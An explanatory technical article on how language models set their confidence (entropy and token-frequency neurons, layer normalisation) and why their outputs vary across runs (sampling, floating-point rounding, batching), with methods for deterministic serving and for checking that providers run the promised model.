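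A neuron that writes to the null space still makes the residual stream longer, and the normalisation divides by that length. Suppose that W w is exactly zero, that w is perpendicular to a, and that both vectors have a mean of zero. If W absorbs γ, and β and ε are zero, the logits for a stream with d entries are

z = √d · W a / √(|a|² + n²|w|²)

The neuron appears only in the denominator. Compared with an inactive neuron (n = 0), it multiplies every logit by

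1 / √(1 + (n|w|/|a|)²)

The table applies this factor to logits of 3, 1 and 0.

| Length of the neuron's output relative to the rest of the stream | Factor | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.12, 0.71, 0 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95, 0.32, 0 | 0.52 | 1.47 |

The top token stays the same in every row. A higher sampling temperature has the same effect, but the neuron can shrink the logits by a different amount at each position in the text.

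In a real network, two tokens that are nearly tied can swap order. This can happen because the smallest singular values are not exactly zero, or because the offset β adds a fixed amount to each logit that does not shrink with the rest.

Some neurons raise confidence in a similar way. In GPT-2 Small, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found a pair with opposite effects, an entropy neuron and an "anti-entropy" neuron. The formula offers an explanation. If other components have already added an amount b along the direction of w, then

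|h|² = |a|² + (b + n|w|)²

When b and n have opposite signs, the neuron can shorten the stream. If b is −1.73|a| and the neuron adds 1.73|a|, the two cancel, and the top probability in the example rises from 0.63 to 0.84. This could be why increasing an entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy in the study.

### How Stolfo and colleagues tested this

Stolfo and colleagues first looked for neurons with a large weight norm |w|. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Among these, they selected neurons with little direct influence on the relative sizes of the logits:

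LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (W_t · w) / (|W_t| |w|)

Here W_t is the row of W for token t. The measure uses variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They then tested whether these neurons act through the normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average n̄, which changes the final vector to

h′ = h + (n̄ − n) w

and measured the average absolute change in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They did this twice. For the total effect, the normalisation computed a new divisor from h′. For the direct effect, it kept the old divisor from h. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

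1 − direct effect / total effect

If the loss changes by 0.010 with the new divisor and by 0.002 with the old one, this share is 80%.

The researchers compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects were about equal. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total.

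Entropy neurons also appear in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The share of their effect that passes through the normalisation was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the effect in those two families must have another explanation. Training with dropout may account for some of the variation between models. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

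### How often the answer changes

A large weight norm is not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than its other neurons. The paper therefore selected entropy neurons only by LogitVar and by how much of w lies in the null space.

They also measured how often these neurons affect a model's answer. They gave models a false statement followed by an unfinished sentence about the same fact, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", recall "France" or answer something else. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activations changed which of these three categories the answer fell into in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases, depending on the model. The rate of changed answers may be a little higher, because the count omits changes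 within the "something else" category.

When Tighidet and colleagues instead set the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B to unusually high activations, about three standard deviations above average, the category changed in 99.5% of cases. As n grows, the contribution of a to the logits approaches zero, and eventually even a weak direct effect of w can determine the top token, which shrinking all logits equally cannot do. The neurons therefore preserve the top choice only when their activations are within the normal range.

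### When lower confidence helps

Lowering confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong and increases it when the model is right. In the example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 if the first token is correct. If the third token is correct, the loss falls from 3.17 to 1.96. If the correct token is always either the first or the third, halving the logits lowers the average loss when the third is correct more than about 20% of the time.

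Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 2378 of GPT-2 Small's last layer. They capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the loss on each token. With the cap, the model did slightly better where it was already right and much worse on some confident errors. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

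Unlike a single temperature setting for the whole model, a neuron of this kind can lower confidence more on likely errors than on likely correct predictions, because its activation varies with the input. This would improve the ranking of errors as well as calibration. The experiments measured loss and entropy, so they do not show how much either one would improve.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

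Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly. If a model could learn nothing from the context, it would predict best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, predictions with higher entropy were closer to these frequencies.

A token frequency neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency f:

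z′_t = z_t + c (ln f_t − average of ln f)

A positive c shifts probability towards common tokens, and a negative c shifts it towards rare ones. Suppose the model gives a rare word a probability of 0.8 and a word 100 times as common a probability of 0.2. With c = 0.2, the odds of the common word rise by a factor of 100^0.2, or 2.5, and its probability rises to 0.39. With c above 0.30, the common word becomes the top choice. A token frequency neuron can therefore change the answer more easily than an entropy neuron.

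To find these neurons, the researchers ablated each one and then restored the part of the logits that follows word frequency. If this removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, the neuron acted largely through word frequency. In Pythia 1B, ablating such neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the word frequencies about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

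Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M raises entropy and brings the predictions closer to the token frequencies, but surprisingly it does so by lowering the logits of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and continued training the model so it could adapt. A control model had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

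In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons reduced the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control model. In the model without normalisation, the same ablation had no measurable effect on entropy or loss. The three neurons still had large weights and a low LogitVar, so an engineer who examined only the weights would have mistaken them for working entropy neurons.

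The model without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average entropy was about 12% lower than the original's, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. Losing the top three neurons explains only part of this, since ablating them in the original model reduced entropy by much less.

A comparison in GPT-2 Small suggests another cause. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the control model, its average entropy matched that of the model without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. Models with the same average entropy can be confident about different tokens. The researchers suggest that without normalisation, the attention and MLP layers receive inputs of more variable size, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty. Part of the difference in loss could also come from less accurate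 predictions rather than overconfidence.

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, complicates the explanation. Extra training alone reduced its entropy by 1.6%, more than the 0.6% reduction in the version without normalisation, so training can make a model more confident. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL also changed confidence in the opposite direction than it did in the smaller models. A large weight norm and a low LogitVar can therefore identify neurons that affect confidence, but they don't show whether those neurons raise or lower it.

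### Control points, not the origin of doubt

Entropy neurons are control points, like the final-layer component in the blurred-photograph example. They respond to what earlier layers compute, so their activity does not show where the uncertainty arose.

No attention head reads the residual stream after the last MLP layer, so these neurons can affect later text only through the choice of the next token. If the software always picks the most probable token, ablating them will rarely change the text, including statements such as "I am 90% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers the hypothesis that the same signals determine both a model's answer and the confidence it puts into words. Even if this is true, the shared signals must come from earlier in the network or from the text already written.

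Like the lender in the earlier example, a model's owner could in principle lower the model's confidence covertly, this time by enlarging the output weights of a few entropy neurons. The model's top answers would barely change, but the same audit could still detect the change.

Entropy neurons can lower confidence even when there is little reason for doubt. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. The model became much more confident during the copy, but entropy neuron 2378 also became more active. When the researchers held the neuron's activation at its level from the first passage, entropy during the copy fell by up to a further 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in ordinary text, the reduction was up to 20%. Much of the neuron's activity depended on induction heads, the attention heads that detect and continue repeated text.

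*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found the same connection in models that answer questions from a supplied document. A correct answer often copies words from the document. Copying makes the model more confident overall, but it also activates the entropy neurons, which partly cancel this gain. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers argue that a correct answer can therefore look uncertain.

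The proposed remedy is to multiply the entropy by an attention measure that is low when the induction heads are active. The table shows the AUROC for detecting which answers to a set of web search questions contain unsupported statements.

| Model | Highest token entropy | Attention measure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

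The product was better than entropy alone for all three models, but most of the gain could come from the attention measure, which also did better than entropy. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons, recalculate the entropy, and check whether it detects errors better.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The ablations by Kuleshova and colleagues are the closest replication from 2026. They cover three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions. The results suggest that entropy neurons still work after this training, but not that they cause the overconfidence that often follows it.

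*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training. The entropy neurons were largely the same, so the paper concludes that the change in confidence cannot be due to them. This conclusion is too strong, because the same neurons can activate differently when earlier layers change. In the GPT-2 model without normalisation, for example, the entropy neurons looked the same but had no effect. To rule the neurons out, Du and colleagues would have to compare their activations, and the effects of ablating them, before and after post-training.

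Reasoning models need a similar test. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this training can greatly reduce the entropy of a model's predictions, and that larger reductions go with worse calibration. The paper attributed the reduction mainly to tokens that the training rewards, and did not link it to particular neurons.

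No published study appears to have ablated entropy neurons in a reasoning model during long chains of reasoning, or in any model with more than 13 billion parameters. Researchers could record the neurons' activations on the same text before and after reinforcement learning. If the activations fell, they could restore them to their earlier levels and measure how much of the lost entropy and calibration returns.

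## Randomness from sampling, arithmetic and batching

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even when its weights stay the same. Part of this variation is deliberate, because each token is drawn at random, and the rest comes from rounding errors that differ from run to run. Developers can turn off the random draw with a setting, but to remove the variation from rounding they have to change how the server does its arithmetic.

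### Temperature and seeded sampling

The main setting for deliberate randomness is the temperature T. The software divides every logit by T before applying the softmax:

p = softmax(z/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that chooses among four actions with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. For simplicity, each action is a single token.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
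|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top action, and a high one spreads it out. Since the formula cannot divide by zero, most software handles a temperature of 0 by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With T = 1 and p = 0.8, the agent above would choose only between looking up the order and escalating, with rescaled probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24.

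The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Reusing a seed therefore makes the draws repeatable, provided that each request gets the same numbers in the same order. This can fail on a shared server if one sequence supplies all the requests processed together, because the numbers a request receives can then depend on its place in the batch.

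Gumbel-max sampling makes it easier to give each request its own random numbers. For every token, the software generates a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise gᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest score sᵢ:

sᵢ = zᵢ/T + gᵢ, with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. To see why, rewrite the score as

exp(−sᵢ) = −ln(uᵢ) / exp(zᵢ/T)

The right-hand side is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate exp(zᵢ/T). The token with the highest score has the shortest waiting time. If the waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

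Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The noise is −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37, so the scores are 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37, and the software picks the second token. With the same three random numbers, it will pick that token again.

SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, has offered this method since September 2025. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, it uses a hash function to compute the noise from a seed that the user can set for each request. The same input and seed then give the same sample, even at temperatures above 0, but only if the logits are also the same in every run, which they are not on most servers.

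### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by an AI company from September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for 1 followed by 20 zeros:

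(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the standard 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The article also gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives). Shuffling and summing them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

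Language models usually run in low-precision formats. BF16, the most common, has only 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for the 32-bit format FP32. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 comes first or second, each small number is less than half a step and is rounded away, so the total is 1. In FP32, the total is the same in both cases.

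Such errors rarely matter when one token is far more probable than the others, but they can change the choice when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have caused the change.

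The chosen token then becomes part of the input for all later tokens. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two answers to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. The study compared tokens position by position, so one extra word could misalign the rest of an answer without changing its meaning much.

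For an AI agent, a small difference in text can have practical consequences. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries that differ by only a few tokens, where one selects active customers and the other selects both active and pending ones.

### Twelve settings, one set of prompts

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve settings, combining two types of GPU (the processor that runs most language models), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. A batch is a group of requests that the server processes together. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve settings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

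| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is very high, about the same as the 9.13 points expected if a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems. This estimate comes from only twelve settings, so it is uncertain by about a fifth, but greedy decoding clearly did not make this model's score stable. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and none in FP32.

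The small number of problems also makes the score less stable, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. In BF16, over 90% of its answers differed between settings somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of these differences evidently either did not change whether the final answer was right or cancelled out over the test.

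The evidence is weaker for random sampling. Yuan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over repeated random answers and measured how much the averages varied across six settings. With 16 answers per AIME problem, the standard deviation for the first model was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 answers, the order reversed, to 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Much of this variation probably comes from the random draws.

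Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed between settings. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller and flips rarer, but the order of addition can still vary.

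### The dispute over the cause

Researchers agree that the order of addition changes but disagree about why. The common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the order depends on thread scheduling, because a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish.

Thinking Machines Lab considers this account mostly wrong for language models. Thread timing matters when a program uses atomic adds, which let many threads add to one shared total as they finish, but the forward pass of a typical language model contains none. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, even though the threads ran in parallel.

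In the lab's account, the forward pass is repeatable for a fixed batch, but the batch size varies with the server's load because the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time. The GPU's summation routines use the fastest method for each batch size, and different methods add numbers in different orders. The same request can therefore produce different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet, even though nothing random happens inside the GPU.

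The lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row by a matrix, both alone and in a batch of 2,048. The results should have been the same, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds products of up to a million that nearly cancel, but it shows that batch size alone can change a result.

The missing property is batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. The strongest evidence for the lab's account is that adding batch invariance removed the variation in the lab's main experiment, described below. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit either account, because each of their settings changed something that can affect the order of addition. Atomic adds remain a possible cause in other software, and they are common in one step of training.

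### Where batch size enters the network

Most operations in a transformer treat each number separately, so batch size has no effect on them. The exceptions are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which add up many numbers.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic mechanism with a two-processor GPU that adds up the four numbers in each row of a table. If the batch has only one row, the GPU splits it so that both processors have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The same row may therefore give a different total, because the two orders of addition can round differently.

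**Normalisation.** Many current models divide each token's vector by the square root of its average squared value, which requires a sum over the whole vector. When the batch has many tokens, each processor can handle whole vectors, but when it has few, a fast routine splits each vector among several processors, which changes the order of the additions.

In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products. GPUs divide the output matrix into tiles and compute them in parallel. A 1,024 by 1,024 output makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy the 114 processors of the GPU that Gond and colleagues used. The routine may then split each sum across processors. For very small batches, it may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add the products in a different order.

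**Attention.** In long texts, the GPU usually splits an attention head's sum over earlier tokens into parts. If the number of parts varies with the load, the result depends on the batch. It can also depend on how much of the text the server has already processed and stored. Suppose a routine works in blocks of 32 tokens and treats stored and new tokens separately. With 80 stored and 48 new tokens, it adds five partial sums, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it adds only four.

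Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order in all three operations. For attention, it fixed the size of each part of the text instead of the number of parts. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens always has three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever the load.

Even batch-invariant routines can't prevent variation in output if the server chooses between them based on the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems on SGLang with greedy decoding, sending 8 at a time, 64 at a time or all at once. With the standard settings, the load changed the text of 790 answers by Qwen3-30B-A3B and the final result of 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 results. The changes in results nearly cancelled out, so each model's accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy varied far less than on AIME'24, partly because the school mathematics test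 has many more problems and these models solve about 94% of them.

### From 80 answers to one

In Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment, Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

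Adding numbers in a fixed order makes the rounding errors the same each time, but it does not make the sum more accurate. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode was about as accurate as the standard one.

The fix also made the server slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a version that had an improved attention routine. Batch-invariant routines are slower because they must use one order for every batch size, even where another order would use the processors better. They also slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

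### Cheaper ways to get repeatable answers

Several methods from 2026 keep most of the fast routines by relying on a weaker property, position invariance, which means that a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size. Many standard routines have this property, so a server can fix the batch size instead of rewriting them.

Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone. During text generation, they pad the batch with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256. They also tie the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch. On three large models, their method gave 15% to 324% higher throughput than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program. It suits busy servers best, and was slower than the batch-invariant mode when there was only one active request and more than 64 places to fill. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of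 the batch.

Gond and colleagues use verified speculation, which checks the text after the server has generated it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its usual fast routines.
2. It runs the model over these tokens again in a group of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and discards the rest.
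4. It also replaces the stored attention data with the values from the check, because small errors there could affect later tokens.

The check is fairly quick because the model can process tokens in parallel when it already has the text. Each check confirms at least one new token, so the server always makes progress. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the server recomputed 11% of the tokens in the worst of eight tests. Requests that don't need a repeatable answer skip the check.

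In a third approach, Xin and colleagues keep fast routines that are already batch-invariant and fix the few values through which the batch affects which routine runs. Their program found six such values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it tunes them for the expected traffic.

| Method | Cost compared with standard serving | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 62% more time | Qwen3-8B on one GPU |
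| SGLang's first deterministic mode (LMSYS) | 34% more time on average | Qwen3-8B on one GPU |
| Verified speculation (Gond and colleagues) | 2% lower throughput | Llama-3.1-8B, one of eleven requests repeatable |
| *BlockLock* | 5–7% more time | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, batches of four |
| Fixed selection of routines (Xin and colleagues) | 4–17% more time per token | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs |

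The tests differ in models, hardware and load, so the table does not rank the methods. Xin and colleagues did compare their method directly with their own adaptation of verified speculation. When requests arrived over time, their method was faster even if only 2% of the requests in the other system had to be repeatable. For a large collection of long documents, verified speculation was up to 2.6% faster when at most a fifth of the requests had to be repeatable. Xin and colleagues' method also depends on stable traffic. In the worst mismatch, processing long documents took four times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for those documents.

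### Different numbers of GPUs

All these methods depend on the number of GPUs staying the same. Large models often run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. Going from two GPUs to four divides the sums differently, which changes the rounding.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this with a fixed tree of additions. Suppose a sum has eight partial results, and the order is always

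[(1 + 2) + (3 + 4)] + [(5 + 6) + (7 + 8)]

One GPU can do the whole calculation, two can compute one square bracket each, or four can add one pair each. All three setups add the same numbers in the same order.

This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a server generates answers and a separate program trains the model on them. The two programs often divide the model among GPUs differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. As a result, the model learns from answers that effectively come from a slightly different model. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 training steps under standard software, but rose to 0.84 when both programs used identical arithmetic. They chose a training recipe already known to collapse, so the result does not show how often this happens. Thinking Machines Lab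 saw a similar collapse and found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it, without identical arithmetic.

### How much the token probabilities vary

Comparing texts reveals only the rounding errors that change a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves. They ran questions 50 times on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each time in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so the preceding text was always the same.

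The probabilities of most tokens hardly changed, but those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The pattern was much the same on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei processor, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the difference comes from the softmax. For a small change in a token's logit,

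change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in logit

Raising a token's logit by 0.1 increases a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but one of 0.990 only to 0.991. So although rounding errors enter throughout the network, they mainly affect the text where the model is undecided between tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that one could estimate a model's sensitivity to these errors from the probabilities in a single run.

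A fixed seed keeps the Gumbel noise identical, but without batch invariance the logits can still change. The same formula implies that, with two candidate tokens, the chance of this altering the pick equals the resulting change in probability. In the example, that chance is 2.5% when the model is undecided and 0.1% when it is confident. A long answer contains many tokens, so even a seeded run will often diverge eventually.

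The evidence on batch size is inconsistent. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches (2 to 16 requests), while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones (32 to 8). At each batch size, Fu and colleagues varied the other questions in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs.

Numerical variation can also distort measurements of uncertainty. An engineer who estimates a model's uncertainty from how much its repeated answers differ is measuring both the spread of the model's probabilities and the effects of the server. Yuan and colleagues warn that this can greatly overstate the model's uncertainty. The risk is greatest with greedy decoding, which makes no random draws, so all the variation comes from the system.

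### Other requests and the choice of experts

The evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to the rest of the batch than models without experts. They could be, because rounding errors can change which expert a router picks when scores are nearly tied. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five different batches. Qwen3-8B, a model without experts, gave two different answers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave four. In five more runs of the experiment, Qwen3-8B gave one answer and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two.

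Xin and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether routing to experts makes a model's output more sensitive to load and batching. Load changed more texts for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts. But when they tested whether a request's probabilities stayed identical in different batches, the standard version of SGLang failed 5 of 26 tests with Qwen and 9 of 26 with Llama. The models also differ in size and training, so neither comparison isolates the router's effect.

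Some systems deliberately let other requests influence the choice of experts, because the GPU has to load more weights from memory when a batch uses more experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token only its highest-ranked experts and fills the remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. If a token would normally use experts A and B, but another request has already activated C, the token may use A and C instead. *XShare* (2026) also shares experts within a batch. Its tests combined requests from four different benchmarks and measured how much accuracy the model lost in exchange for speed.

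Batch-invariant arithmetic cannot remove this dependence. Xin and colleagues assume that a request's output is mathematically a function of its own input, so other requests can affect only the rounding. With shared experts, the output would depend on the other requests even without rounding errors. To get repeatable answers from such a system, an engineer would have to switch off the sharing or reproduce the whole batch.

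### Whether determinism hides useful variation

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making determinism the default, because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. The paper distinguishes three goals. Bitwise determinism requires identical output every time, distributional reproducibility requires only that different answers appear with stable frequencies, and semantic stability requires only that the meaning stays the same. The paper favors the last two but accepts that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and some audits.

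Joshi and colleagues' strongest example is that single deterministic runs underestimate rare failures in safety tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 1,000 random draws, greedy decoding will probably never reveal it, while a test with 1,000 independent draws has a 63% chance of finding it at least once. They also report that single deterministic runs made models look more reliable at following instructions than they were when the wording changed.

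This is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer, but not against batch invariance. A batch-invariant server can still sample at any temperature, and 1,000 seeds give 1,000 draws. The variation that batch invariance removes is a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman experiment, the split of 992 to 8 reflected the batches that happened to form on the server, though the model's probabilities for the two tokens may have been almost equal. If one of the 1,000 seeded draws produces a dangerous answer, a tester can reproduce it exactly from its seed on a batch-invariant server, while the same seed may produce a harmless answer on an ordinary server.

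## Checking that a provider ran the model it promised

Arithmetic on ordinary servers is not fully repeatable, so even honest runs of the same model differ. If a customer with a copy of the model generates an answer again and gets a different result, the mismatch is only weak evidence of cheating. This makes it hard for the customer, who sees only the text, to detect a provider that saves money by serving a smaller model or by quantising the promised one, which means storing its weights in, for example, 4 bits each instead of 16.

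### Two serving failures

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, so other companies can sell access to it. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each provider and recorded when the model called a tool, such as a search function, instead of replying in text. It compared these results with those from its own service using an F1 score, which is 100% if both call tools on the same requests. Because sampling is random, repeated runs of Moonshot's own service scored only 84% on average, and Moonshot accepted any score above 80%.

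In November 2025, two providers of K2-0905 fell short, Groq with an F1 score of 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%. Nebius's model called tools 644 times, compared with 1,274 for the official service. Together with its F1 score, these counts imply that it missed about three fifths of the official service's calls.

Moonshot also checked whether each tool call had a valid format. Only 72–73% of calls did with four commercial providers and the open-source program SGLang, and only 76% with vLLM. The providers may therefore have just run standard software without the format enforcement that Moonshot recommends. There were other innocent causes too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from April 2026, attributes many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends newer chat templates, the files that set how the software formats a conversation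 for the model.

Anthropic had trouble on its own servers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
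- A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could vanish when engineers turned on debugging tools.

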